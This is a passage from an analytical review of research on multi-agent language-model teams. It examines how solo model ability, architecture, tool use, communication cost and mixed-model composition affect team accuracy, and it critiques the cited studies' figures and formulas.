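In their most informative result, every model that started in a correct majority ended up correct more than 97% of the time. From a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the correct answer 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time in one of its teams. If agents only counted answers, they would be as likely to abandon a correct majority as a wrong one of the same size. Flash-Lite behaved almost like this, as the agents in the martingale model do, while the stronger models moved towards the correct answer. The rates also depend on the other models in the team, so they don't measure each model's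 judgement alone.

### What the messages cost

Agents that use tools pay for communication in extra turns. Kim and colleagues report these averages over their six benchmarks:

| Architecture | Turns per task | Overhead | Messages per turn | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 0 | 37.0% |
| Debate | 26.1 | 263% | 0.41 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 0.39 | 46.3% |
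| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 0.24 | 45.2% |

The three kinds of team that exchange messages took about four to six times as many turns as a single agent, but their average success rates were within 1.5 points of the single agent's. These averages include large gains in finance and large losses in crafting. Independent teams did much worse, but that doesn't show that messages help, because those teams also didn't vote.

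Kim and colleagues report token figures that contradict each other. They write that all systems used the same number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per task. But they also report that a hybrid team had nearly the same success rate as a single agent and only a fifth as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which would require almost five times as many tokens.

They also fitted a formula for the number of turns that n agents take:

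turns = 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724.

The fit gives 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten, so doubling a team from three to six nearly triples the turns. But the number of agents alone is a poor guide to the number of turns, since three independent agents took 11.4 and three debating agents took 26.1. The fit uses averages from teams of at most four, so the figures for six and ten agents are extrapolations.

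Kim and colleagues infer from this growth that each agent has too little room to reason once a team exceeds three or four members. Their own test of team size doesn't support so low a limit. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, and the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro's centralised teams diminished only beyond five agents.

### A formula for messages

Kim and colleagues report another formula, which relates the success rate S to the number of messages per turn, c:

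S = 0.73 + 0.28 ln c.

For debate, c = 0.41 gives 48.0%, and for centralised teams, c = 0.39 gives 46.6%. Both are within half a percentage point of the reported rates. For hybrid teams, c = 0.24 gives 33.0%, but the reported rate is 45.2%.

The two successes are very weak evidence for the formula, because any two points lie on some curve of this form. The curve through the debate and centralised averages has a slope of 0.28 and an intercept of 0.73. Only the hybrid average tests the formula, and there the formula is wrong by 12 points. Kim and colleagues say that the formula explains 68% of the variation in success, but it can't explain that much of the variation in these averages.

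Multiplying messages per turn by turns gives 10 to 11 messages per task for each kind of team that communicated (debate, centralised and hybrid). Hybrid teams had a lower message density only because they took more turns. Since the totals were so similar, these averages can't show whether more messages would help. In the main regression, neither message density nor overhead had a significant effect, but those measures also have only one value per architecture.

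The rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, was 12.4% in hybrid teams, compared with 3.2% in debate teams and 1.8% in centralised teams. Hybrid teams may therefore have used their extra turns to sort out confusion as well as for useful discussion.

### Does communication weaken the link to solo ability?

If communication didn't affect the answers, a team's answers would match a single agent's about as often as a second solo run would. The 35,660 pairs from Zhao and colleagues allow a rough check. For these pairs, they calculate the accuracy change as the team's result minus the single agent's, so "genuine improvement" appears to mean that the team was right where the single agent was wrong. That happened in at least 6.2% of pairs. Teams were 2.5 percentage points less accurate on average, so they must have been wrong where the single agent was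 right in at least 8.7% of pairs.

Solo and team results therefore agreed on at most 85% of questions. By the earlier estimate, two runs of the same system agree on about 92%, so chance alone would produce rescues on about 4% of all questions and losses on another 4%. On these figures, teamwork added at least two percentage points of rescues and nearly five of losses. The comparison is approximate because the repeated runs covered fewer questions and left out the smallest model. It also can't separate the effect of messages from that of roles. But it suggests that, for small models, teamwork weakens the link between solo and team correctness on individual questions mainly by turning right answers into wrong ones.

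Stronger models might reverse that balance, since those in the logic puzzles were much better at abandoning a wrong majority. Recognising a right answer probably takes much the same ability as finding one, which is what solo tests measure. If so, debate among stronger models would change more of the answers the solo model gets wrong. The solo result on a given question would then predict the debate's result less well, though overall solo scores would better predict which models gain from debating.

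## Does the dependence on solo ability hold when agents call tools?

In most of the tests where a team's result closely followed the model's solo result, the agents only had to write text. Many agents also search the web, read files or run programs, and these steps can fail even when the model's reasoning is sound. For example, an agent that needs a company's 2023 revenue has to choose the tool that retrieves company filings rather than the one that searches the news. It then has to fill in arguments such as the company, year and filing type in a format the tool accepts, find the right figure in the document that comes back, and use it in the next step.

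Dividing tools among specialist agents can make choosing a tool easier, because each agent has fewer options, but it adds the choice of which agent to use. *OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026) describes a system for managing energy use in buildings, with 72 tools, 11 specialist agents and an orchestrator. Each specialist may use only the tools on its own list, and the orchestrator must first pick the right specialist. The paper therefore scores the choice of agent, the choice of tool and the arguments separately.

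### How one wrong call spreads

In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) measured how much an early mistake harms later tool calls. Models had to make chains of up to eight calls. Each tool returned a number, and the right tool to call next depended on whether it was even or odd. In one condition, they gave the model a correct history before each call. In the other, the model continued from its own earlier calls.

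In chains of six, Llama 3.1 8B got 57.2% of calls right when given a correct history and 17.9% when working from its own. Another small model, ALLaM-2-7B, got 47.5% and 15.0%. Earlier mistakes reduced both models' accuracy by nearly 70%. Qwen3.6 27B made no mistakes in 298 calls, so it had no earlier errors to lower its accuracy.

Much of that loss comes from how the calls were scored. A call counted as right only if it matched the original chain. After one wrong tool the numbers no longer matched, so later calls had almost no chance of counting, and none of 869 did. Noorain and colleagues rescored the calls by whether the model had continued correctly from the number it actually had. On that measure, an earlier mistake reduced accuracy by about 15% for Llama and 32% for ALLaM. The models could often still make a sensible next call, but it no longer led to the right answer.

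A second agent that caught the first wrong call could therefore prevent later mistakes in the chain. But that call may be hard to catch. All 389 mistakes that followed a correct history were wrong choices of tool, and a wrong tool can return a plausible number without an error message.

### GAIA with six small models

Zhao and colleagues repeated their comparison of architectures on GAIA, whose 165 questions often require web searches, files or calculations. They used their five original models and Qwen3-14B. Each agent could take up to ten steps and use a search engine, a calculator, a file reader, a Python interpreter, and a separate model that describes images. The last column of the table gives the share of each model's tool calls that failed.

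| Model | Base model | Single agent | Hybrid | Centralised | Debate | Sequential | Failed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.8% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 4.2% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.8% | 18.2% | 15.8% | 22.4% | 14.5% | 19.4% | 15.7% |
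| Qwen3-8B | 23.6% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 21.8% | 17.0% | 19.4% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4% | 22.4% | 24.2% | 20.6% | 7.9% | 21.8% | 18.6% |

Models with higher solo scores also made better teams when agents called tools. The correlation between a model's solo score and the average score of its four teams is 0.98, mostly because the models fall into two separate groups. Three models score below 5% both alone and in the average team, and the other three score about 20% in both cases. Among the weaker three, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest solo score but the best teams on average. Among the stronger three, the team averages follow the order of the solo scores but differ by less than two points.

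Most differences between a model's solo score and its teams' scores are small. Qwen3-4B's gain from 18.8% to 22.4% in a centralised team is only six more correct answers, which could easily be luck. Two larger changes are less likely to be luck. Llama 3.1 8B went from three correct answers to 15 in a centralised team, and Qwen3-14B fell from 37 to 13 in debate.

The Qwen3-14B debate also shows that the link between solo correctness and team success can weaken on individual questions. The team answered 13 questions correctly, so it must have missed at least 24 (about 65%) of the 37 that the base model got right. Predicting that the team would be right exactly when the base model was right would be wrong on at least 24 questions, while always predicting failure would be wrong on 13.

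### What went wrong in the calls

Over the whole GAIA experiment, the agents made 78,295 tool calls, and 70.8% failed. This average mainly reflects the three weakest models. Given the failure rates in the table, the three stronger models made at most about 17% of the calls.

The weak models often wrote calls that the software rejected or couldn't read, so the tool never ran. The stronger models' failed calls usually ran but ended in an error or an empty result, for instance because a search query was badly chosen. If a model can't write a valid call, three copies of it will probably all have the same trouble. Another agent might be more useful to a model that writes valid calls but searches for the wrong thing.

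GAIA only partly tests tool use for these models. The accuracies in the table imply about 550 right answers across the five architectures, but Zhao and colleagues count only 303 successful runs with at least one tool call. Close to half of the right answers therefore seem to have come from runs that used no tools.

Zhao and colleagues again applied two algorithms that infer causes from observed data. Both identified one direct cause of a right answer, the share of tool calls that succeeded in the first round, with an estimated effect of about 7 percentage points. They treat tool success as another expression of the base model's ability, which seems right but makes the causal claim less secure. Models that write valid calls probably also reason better, and easy questions probably lead to both successful calls and right answers. Correcting malformed calls automatically, and changing nothing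 else, would show how much the failed calls themselves matter.

### A 38-point spread on financial questions

Zhao and colleagues ran a second test, using only Qwen3-4B, on FinanceAgent, a benchmark that requires an agent to find company filings, extract figures and calculate with them. The architecture mattered far more than it had on GAIA.

| Architecture | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
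| Single agent | 40% | 21 minutes |
| Sequential | 40% | 78 minutes |
| Centralised | 22% | 63 minutes |
| Hybrid | 12% | 106 minutes |
| Debate | 2% | 90 minutes |

Yet when the researchers trained their classifier to predict which runs would succeed, the base model's correctness still mattered more than any other feature. Its SHAP correlation was again about 0.96, which shows the direction of its effect on the prediction but not the size. Even a very strong dependence on solo correctness would be compatible with a 38-point spread between architectures.

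To see why, suppose the test has 50 questions, the base model solves 20 of them, and no system solves a question that the base model fails. Based on the scores in the table, the single agent and the sequential team would each solve all 20, the centralised team 11, the hybrid team six and the debate team one, for a total of 58 successes in 250 runs. The next table shows how well someone could predict the outcome of each run with different information.

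| Information available | Best rule | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | Always predict failure | 77% |
| Solo correctness only | Predict success if the base model was right | 83% |
| Both | As above, but predict failure for hybrid and debate teams | 94% |

In this example, the team always fails when the solo model fails, so solo correctness predicts the team's result better than the architecture does. Knowing only the architecture is no better than always predicting failure, because even the best architecture fails more often than it succeeds. But the architecture determines how many of the solo successes the team keeps, and a developer who chose debate over a single agent would lose 19 of the 20 right answers.

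In the real data, some teams probably solved a few questions that the single agent failed. But if the single agent's 40% is the solo baseline, the debate team must have failed at least 95% of the questions the single agent solved, however many of the others it got right.

Zhao and colleagues also report that architecture ranked at or near the top of the features, and conclude that simpler architectures do better. The accuracies support this more directly than the classifier does. They entered architecture in the classifier as a number, from 0 for centralised to 4 for single. These numbers may just follow alphabetical order, in which case the direction of the correlation is not evidence about simplicity.

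### Opposite results on the same benchmark

Kim and colleagues found almost the reverse when they tested nine commercial models on the same benchmark, Finance Agent. Single agents averaged 34.9%. Every kind of team did much better, with centralised teams at 63.1%, debate teams at 60.9%, hybrid teams at 60.4% and independent teams at about 55%.

The size of the gain for each company's models is uncertain. For centralised teams, Kim and colleagues report scores of 63.6% with Anthropic's models, 74.0% with Google's and 79.0% with OpenAI's. These can't all be company averages, because each company has three models and all three scores exceed the overall average of 63.1%. But in each case the team's score is far above the single agent's.

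The solo baseline doesn't explain the conflict. Both baselines, 40% and 34.9%, are below the threshold of about 45%, so the threshold rule predicts that teams can improve on a single agent in both studies, but in one of them they did much worse.

The most obvious difference is the strength of the models. Qwen3-4B is much smaller than most of the models in Kim and colleagues' study, and it may be worse at dividing up a question or combining other agents' findings. But on GAIA, Qwen3-4B scored slightly higher in a centralised team than as a single agent, so it doesn't generally fail in that arrangement. Its single-agent score of 40% is also higher than the average of nine much more capable models. That would be surprising if the two studies measured the same thing, which suggests that the test conditions matter too.

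One such condition is how the teams divided the work. Kim and colleagues describe a centralised team in which one agent looked at news and regulation, another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and an orchestrator combined their findings. In Zhao and colleagues' standard centralised team, a mathematics agent, a science agent and a coding agent all answer the whole question. If the team kept those roles for finance, its three agents each attempted the same search instead of dividing it between them.

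The studies also set different limits on their single agents. Kim and colleagues list a limit of ten steps for the single agent, while three workers with three steps in each of five rounds could take 45 in total. They describe single agents that spent their later turns searching one source after another without covering enough. Zhao and colleagues allowed 20 turns with up to five tool calls in each, and they stored retrieved filings so that repeated requests didn't fail. Adding agents to widen the search is less necessary when a single agent can make up to 100 calls.

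Scoring may matter as much. The questions in Kim and colleagues' study come with experts' lists of what a good answer should contain, whereas Zhao and colleagues required an exact match with the correct figure. Adding findings to an answer can satisfy more items on a list, but it can't correct a wrong figure and may stop a correct answer from matching exactly.

The independent teams gained about 20 points over the single agent, even though their agents never communicated, and the centralised teams gained 28. If the independent teams' score is reliable, three agents searching and reporting everything they found achieved roughly 70% of the centralised gain without any coordination.

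The way votes are counted may also have contributed to the debate teams' result, which was 2% in one study and 61% in the other. A majority vote needs at least two agents to give the same answer, but a program can easily treat "$4.2 billion" and "4,200 million" as different. This may have happened in Zhao and colleagues' test of voting on school arithmetic. It could also have lowered the debate scores on FinanceAgent, but it wouldn't explain the centralised and hybrid teams' losses, because those teams don't vote.

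On present evidence, budgets, scoring and the division of labour together explain the conflict at least as well as model strength does. Running a stronger model in Zhao and colleagues' released code would separate the model's effect from that of these other factors.

### Does the number of tools matter?

According to Kim and colleagues, teams do worse on tasks with many tools. Each agent has only part of the budget, they argue, and so too little room to manage a complicated set of tools. Their six benchmarks give this picture, with changes relative to the single agent's score:

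| Benchmark | Tools | Worst and best team |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 2 | −19%, +2% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 3 | −35%, +9% |
| PlanCraft | 4 | −70%, −39% |
| Finance Agent | 5 | +57%, +81% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | −15%, −2% |
| Workbench | 16 | −11%, +6% |

Workbench, a set of office tasks such as managing calendars, email and customer records, has by far the most tools. Debate teams scored 66.4% on it, against 62.9% for the single agent, and centralised and hybrid teams scored about 62%. (Elsewhere in the paper, the hybrid teams' score is 21%, which contradicts the 62% figure.) Teams did much worse on PlanCraft, which has only four tools.

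The claim rests on one term in the regression, the number of tools multiplied by efficiency, which has a coefficient of −0.096 (p = 0.002). Efficiency is the success rate divided by the ratio of the system's turns to a single agent's. It is 0.466 for single agents and between 0.074 and 0.234 for teams.

The negative sign of that weight conflicts with Kim and colleagues' interpretation. It means that high efficiency goes with a less favourable score as the number of tools rises. Single agents are the efficient systems, so this term by itself favours teams on tasks with many tools. The net prediction also depends on other terms that change when a team replaces a single agent. But in Kim and colleagues' worked example, the regression favours a debate team for a task with 16 tools and a single agent for one with four.

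The term is also statistically fragile. It remained significant after correction for testing many predictors, but its p-value rose to 0.205 when the researchers treated each benchmark as a cluster. Each benchmark has its own number of tools, so there are effectively only six data points for the effect of tool count, and the benchmarks differ in many other ways. Jiang and colleagues' *OptAgent* design suits the question better because it varies, within one system, whether a task needs one tool or several and one agent or several.

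What the tools can do may be more important than how many there are. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, gave the same models different ways to operate three kinds of business software. One agent had a ready-made catalogue of tools. Another had only a terminal, in which it could write and run its own commands. These are the success rates with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

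| Software | Tools in catalogue | With catalogue | With terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow (IT support) | 83 | 11.5% | 73.6% |
| GitLab (software development) | 81 | 45.2% | 76.5% |
| ERPNext (business records) | 7 | 55.6% | 67.6% |

The two large catalogues are almost the same size, but the agent did four times as well with one as with the other. Bechard and colleagues explain that many ServiceNow tasks required actions that no tool in the catalogue could perform, while ERPNext's seven tools could work on any type of record.

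A model's solo score can change greatly with its tools, which complicates any prediction from a solo baseline. Over all 729 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.9% with the catalogues and 72.7% with a terminal. Under the threshold rule, a team might help the agent with the catalogues but would be pointless for the one with a terminal. More agents with the same catalogue couldn't perform an action missing from that catalogue, so a low solo score can be a reason to change the tools before adding a team.

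### Do models of middling ability gain most?

Very weak models may be unable to use help, and very strong ones may not need it. *GISclaw* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits the second possibility. Its agents wrote Python code to analyse maps and other geographical data in 50 tasks that averaged about six steps each. The researchers compared a single agent with a pair in which a planner divided the task into three to seven steps and a worker carried them out. The planner could revise the plan up to twice if the worker failed. Both agents in the pair used the same model, and the researchers ran every combination three times.

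The last two columns of the table show the success rate multiplied by the average accuracy of successful outputs, so failed tasks count as zero.

| Model | Success: single, pair | Accuracy over all tasks: single, pair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 52.0%, 78.7% | 29%, 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.3%, 89.3% | 36%, 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7%, 93.3% | 58%, 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.7%, 86.7% | 61%, 47% |
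| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.3%, 89.3% | 62%, 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100%, 96.7% | 56%, 49% |

The weakest model gained 26.7 points in success rate, and the other five lost between 2 and 10. On a score combining success with several measures of quality, all six differences were statistically significant, although the tests treated three runs of the same task as separate tasks.

The gain is smaller when measured by accuracy. The 14-billion-parameter model finished many more tasks in a pair than alone, but its successful outputs were less accurate on average, at 43% compared with 55% alone. Across all tasks, accuracy rose by only about five percentage points. Pairing seems to have helped the model finish tasks more than it helped with getting the analysis right.

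Han and colleagues put an expert's workflow into every prompt, which also limited what the planner could contribute, because even the single agent already had instructions on which steps to take. The smallest model's gain therefore probably came from doing the steps separately, with up to ten attempts at each. That model also had the shortest context window (32,000 tokens, compared with at least 128,000 for the others), so shorter tasks may have suited it regardless of its ability.

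Changing the earlier arithmetic shows how the gain could peak at middling solo scores. Suppose a team loses 10% of the solo model's successes, and its rescue rate is half the solo score s, because a better model is better at repairing failures. The gain is then s(1 − s)/2 − 0.1s.

| Solo score | Rescue rate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | +1.9 |
| 20% | 10% | +6 |
| 40% | 20% | +8 |
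| 60% | 30% | +6 |
| 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 95% | 47.5% | −7.1 |

There is little evidence for such a curve. Han and colleagues tested only one model with a solo score below 90%, so their results can show gains falling among strong models but not rising among weaker ones. On GAIA, where solo scores were between 2% and 24%, gains didn't grow with ability. The average team scored below the base model for five of the six models, and the exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest solo score. The expert-designed finance team described earlier fits the rising half of the curve, since GPT-5, which scored 57% alone, gained far more from it than GPT-4o, which scored 22%.

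A middling solo score isn't enough to produce a gain. Qwen3-4B scored 40% alone on FinanceAgent, where the curve in the example peaks, and none of its four teams did better. The 14-billion-parameter model in Han and colleagues' study scored 52% alone, above the supposed threshold, yet improved with a planner and a worker that divided the task into steps. In these two cases, how the agents handled the task explains the direction of the change better than the solo score does.

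## In a team of unequal models, whose solo ability counts?

A team whose members all run on the same model has one solo score. When the members run on different models, a developer could predict the team's result from the best member's score, the average score, or the score of the model in a particular role, such as orchestrator.

Whose solo ability counts depends on how the team reaches its answer. Suppose three agents independently answer questions with two options, and are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. Their majority vote is right 79.2% of the time. Three agents that are each right 70% of the time have the same average, and their vote is right 78.4% of the time, so the average almost determines the vote's accuracy. But if each team always followed its best member, the first would be right 90% of the time and the second 70%. Davidson and colleagues found that the order of speaking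 can also matter when strong and weak models solve mazes together.

### Closer to the best member than to the average

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four different models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The agents first answered alone, then held four rounds of open discussion and voted. On HLE (Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test covering many subjects), the members were GPT-5, which scored 29% working alone, Claude Opus 4 (15%), o4-mini (14%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (12.5%).

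| Benchmark | Average member | Best member | Vote without discussion | Team | Team told whom to trust | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 77.3% | 86.5% | 83% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 67.3% | 78.0% | 73% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 38.3% | 52.0% | 44% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| HLE | 17.6% | 29.0% | 14% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
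| MATH-500 | 51.0% | 73.5% | 61% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

On four of the five benchmarks, the team scored within two points of its best member. It beat the average member by 9 to 13 points on all five. The best member's solo score therefore predicted the team's score better than the average member's did, except on MATH-500, where the team scored about halfway between them.

A vote without discussion did worse than the best member in every case. On HLE it did worse than even the average member, probably because GPT-5 was often the only member with the right answer. Discussion raised the score by 2 to 14 points over the vote but used several times as many model calls.

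Pappu and colleagues present their results as a failure to match the best member, with a shortfall of up to 41.1%. That figure compares the HLE team's 28% with the 47.5% in the last column. A team could reach 47.5% only by following a member with the right answer whenever there was one. The team answered just one fewer question correctly than GPT-5, which a developer could have used instead. The last column also includes lucky guesses. If four agents guess at random on a question with four options, at least one of them is right 68% of the time, but discussion could not reveal which one.

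### Finding the expert or deferring to it

A team can fall short because it fails to identify its most expert member, or because it identifies that member but doesn't defer to it. To separate these causes, the researchers told some teams which agent had the most expertise on each question. They used the answer key to choose that agent, so a developer couldn't give the same hint on questions without one.

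The hint raised scores by an average of 7.2 points, and following it perfectly would have added another 5.9. So on these benchmarks, failing to find the expert lowered scores slightly more than failing to defer to it. Pappu and colleagues conclude that deference was the main problem, but their evidence for this comes from different tasks, which psychologists designed for human groups.

In two of those tasks, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a yacht fire or a crash landing on the moon. In the third, it ranks four candidates in a student election. The teams used one or both of two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers created an expert by giving one agent the information behind the correct ranking. The error is the number of places each item is from its correct position, added up over all items. A random ranking of 15 items would have an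 average error of about 75.

| Task | One expert alone | Team of four experts | One expert in four, not named | One expert in four, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 19.1 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Student election | 2.6 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

Four experts together did about as well as one alone, so the discussion itself did little harm. Teaming an expert with three agents who lacked the information did a lot of harm. Telling the team who the expert was barely helped in the two survival tasks, even though the instructions said to start from the expert's complete ranking and avoid compromises. In one conversation about the moon, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list, explaining that the landing site was in sunlight and that spacesuits control their own temperature. Another agent then proposed eighth place as a compromise.

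Deference may have mattered more here because agents that disagree about a ranking can compromise on an intermediate one, which a multiple-choice question doesn't allow. Transcripts support this for two of the three tasks, where teams whose members proposed more compromises had larger errors. Teams also did worse as they grew from two to eight agents. This is what one would expect if agents average their opinions, because each team had only one expert, whose share of the team fell from a half to an eighth. An automatic search for better instructions for the moon task produced an instruction to copy the expert exactly. This reduced the error from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's 13.6.

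### Strong workers or a strong orchestrator?

In a centralised team, the members also have different jobs. Kim and colleagues tested this on BrowseComp-Plus by pairing a strong and a weak model from the same company: GPT-5 with GPT-5 nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 3.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Company | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | Weak orchestrator, strong workers | All strong |
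|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19% | 21% | 34% |
| Anthropic | 37% | 42% | 43% |
| Google | 18% | 23% | 37% |

Teams with strong workers did better in all three pairs, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the workers' ability matters more than the orchestrator's. But the average difference is only four points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points at 100 tasks per team, so the evidence is weak.

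*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* reaches the opposite conclusion. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3 models to build a team of an orchestrator and three workers, which search the web, write and run code, and read files. They varied the size of the models and whether each agent reasoned at length before acting.

On GAIA, an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator with reasoning scored 23.0%, 23.0% and 23.6% when its workers had 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Making the workers almost 20 times as large added one correct answer out of 165. Without reasoning, the orchestrator scored 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3% with the same workers, so worker size mattered more when the orchestrator planned badly.

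Reasoning helped more than the orchestrator's size in the experiments by Żywot and colleagues, though they attribute the results to the orchestrator's "capacity". With 8-billion-parameter workers and reasoning switched on for every agent, the smaller orchestrator scored 24.8% and one four times as large scored 21.2%.

The study's best-known result is that a team of small models can match a much larger single agent. This table compares systems in which the single agent or the orchestrator reasoned:

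| System | GAIA | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single 8B agent with tools | 21.8% | 40.0% | 45.5% |
| Team of 8B agents | 23.0% | 55.0% | 58.6% |
| Single 32B agent with tools | 23.0% | 45.0% | 60.1% |

On GAIA, the team and the large single agent each answered 38 questions correctly, and the small single agent answered 36. The team matched the large model mainly because the large model was hardly better than the small one on this test.

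The gains on AIME and GPQA are larger, but the workers contributed almost nothing to them. The reasoning orchestrator never called a worker on AIME and called one only five times across 198 GPQA questions. The useful part was a store of notes, from which the orchestrator rebuilt a short summary of the task at each step. Without the notes, the AIME score fell to 36.7%, the same as for the 8B model reasoning without tools. As in the ledger test, a single agent could keep such notes itself.

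The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they use "worker" differently. Kim and colleagues' workers could take several steps in each round, so they had to decide what to search for and which pages to trust. Żywot and colleagues' workers each received a short instruction and sent one response back to the orchestrator, which made all the important decisions. A developer should therefore look at the solo ability of whichever agent makes the hard decisions, whatever it is called. Another difference is that Qwen3 models of different sizes may be closer in ability than GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano.

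### Thirteen mixed teams

Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus, including the six in the table above. A seventh centralised team used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the orchestrator and GPT-5 agents as workers. On average, the seven scored 12.6 points below teams made up only of the stronger model.

That loss is too large to be luck, but its exact size is uncertain because the paper reports two scores for the all-Sonnet 4.5 team, the 43% used here and 32% elsewhere. With the lower score, both Anthropic mixtures would beat the uniform team, and the average loss across the seven would shrink to 9.4 points.

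A weak member can't be the whole explanation. The team that combined Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 had no weak member, yet it scored only 17%, the lowest of all. Models from different companies may misread each other's instructions or reports, but this was the only one of the 13 teams that mixed companies, which is too few to establish that or to show much about mixing model families.

The other six were debate teams:

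| Company | All strong | Two strong, one weak | One strong, two weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 56% | 51% |
| Anthropic | 43% | 45% | 48% |
| Google | 43% | 47% | 37% |

These mixed teams scored 2.0 points higher on average than the uniform teams, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kim and colleagues attribute the small gain largely to the stronger model, but that can't be right, because the uniform teams consisted entirely of the stronger model. Replacing one or two strong debaters with weak ones usually did little harm to the score. As in Pappu and colleagues' discussions, the strongest member's ability predicted the team's result fairly well.

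### Different mistakes or a stronger member?

A mixed team might do better than identical copies because its members make different mistakes, or just because one member is stronger. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations with three-agent debates. Two agents ran on the same model, and the third (the peer) ran on a different one. The study compared how much the two matching agents improved when debating with this peer and when debating with a third copy of their own model.

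Across nine pairings on mathematics problems, the agents gained an average of 9.6 points from a peer that was stronger alone and 0.5 points from one that was weaker. In another test, Qwen-7B agents, which scored 58.7% alone, gained 7.9 points from a peer that scored 67.8% alone and 16.9 points from one that scored 80.2%. When the Qwen-7B agents were wrong and the peer was right, the agents ended up right about 60% of the time with either peer.

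Nilayam and colleagues summarise the pattern in a formula:

gain ≈ peer's solo advantage × share of its corrections that the others accept.

This is partly true by definition. If the peer solves everything the others solve and more, its advantage is exactly the share of questions on which it can correct them. The formula is more informative when each model solves questions that the other misses. On MuSiQue, Gemma-3-12B agents debated with a Qwen-7B peer that was almost 11 points weaker. They accepted 62.5% of its corrections but gained only 1.2 points, because the debate also led them to abandon right answers. The two models made different mistakes, but the agents couldn't identify the right answer reliably enough to gain more.

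In five settings, the debating team's majority answer never beat the peer's best accuracy, although the share of questions that at least one member answered correctly was 5 to 23 percentage points higher. A developer with access to the stronger model would usually do better to call it directly, since the debates used at least 40 times as many tokens as a single call.

Voting may benefit more than debate when team members make different mistakes. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, formed 80 teams of three small open models from different families or generations. Debate accuracy rose with the members' ability, from 75.6% for teams of three weak models to 93.7% for teams of three strong ones. A vote among nine independent answers, three from each member, scored one percentage point higher than debate on average.

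In 19 cases on tests of general knowledge and common sense, debate among a mix of weak or middling models beat the best member's single answer by at least 10 points. The average gain in these cases was 13.5 points from debate and 16.4 from voting. Having one stronger member can't explain these gains, because they are measured against the strongest member. Taking several answers could explain part of them. When Ferreira and colleagues took nine votes from a single model, accuracy rose by an average of 7 to 8 points on the same two tests. A fair test of mixing would compare the mixed vote with nine votes from the best member.

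*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* makes the strongest case for mixing models. With the number of calls held equal, mixed teams consistently beat larger teams of identical agents, both in votes and in debates. If the identical agents use a weaker model than the best one in the mixture, some of that advantage comes from having a stronger member rather than from diversity.

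Mixed teams compare less favourably with the best uniform team. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), most mixed debates scored between the worst and best uniform teams. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested mixed teams of ten, with five agents from each of two models. They scored below the better uniform team in six of eight comparisons. On hard arithmetic problems, a debate between Qwen and Llama agents scored 33.7%, compared with 58.8% for Qwen agents debating among themselves.

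Llama and Ministral were an exception on the same problems. Debates among Llama agents scored 39.3% and debates among Ministral agents 20.7%, but the mixed team scored 62.0%, which neither uniform team's score would have predicted. Debate can lower accuracy, though, so the mixed team's lead over a single Llama agent may have been smaller.
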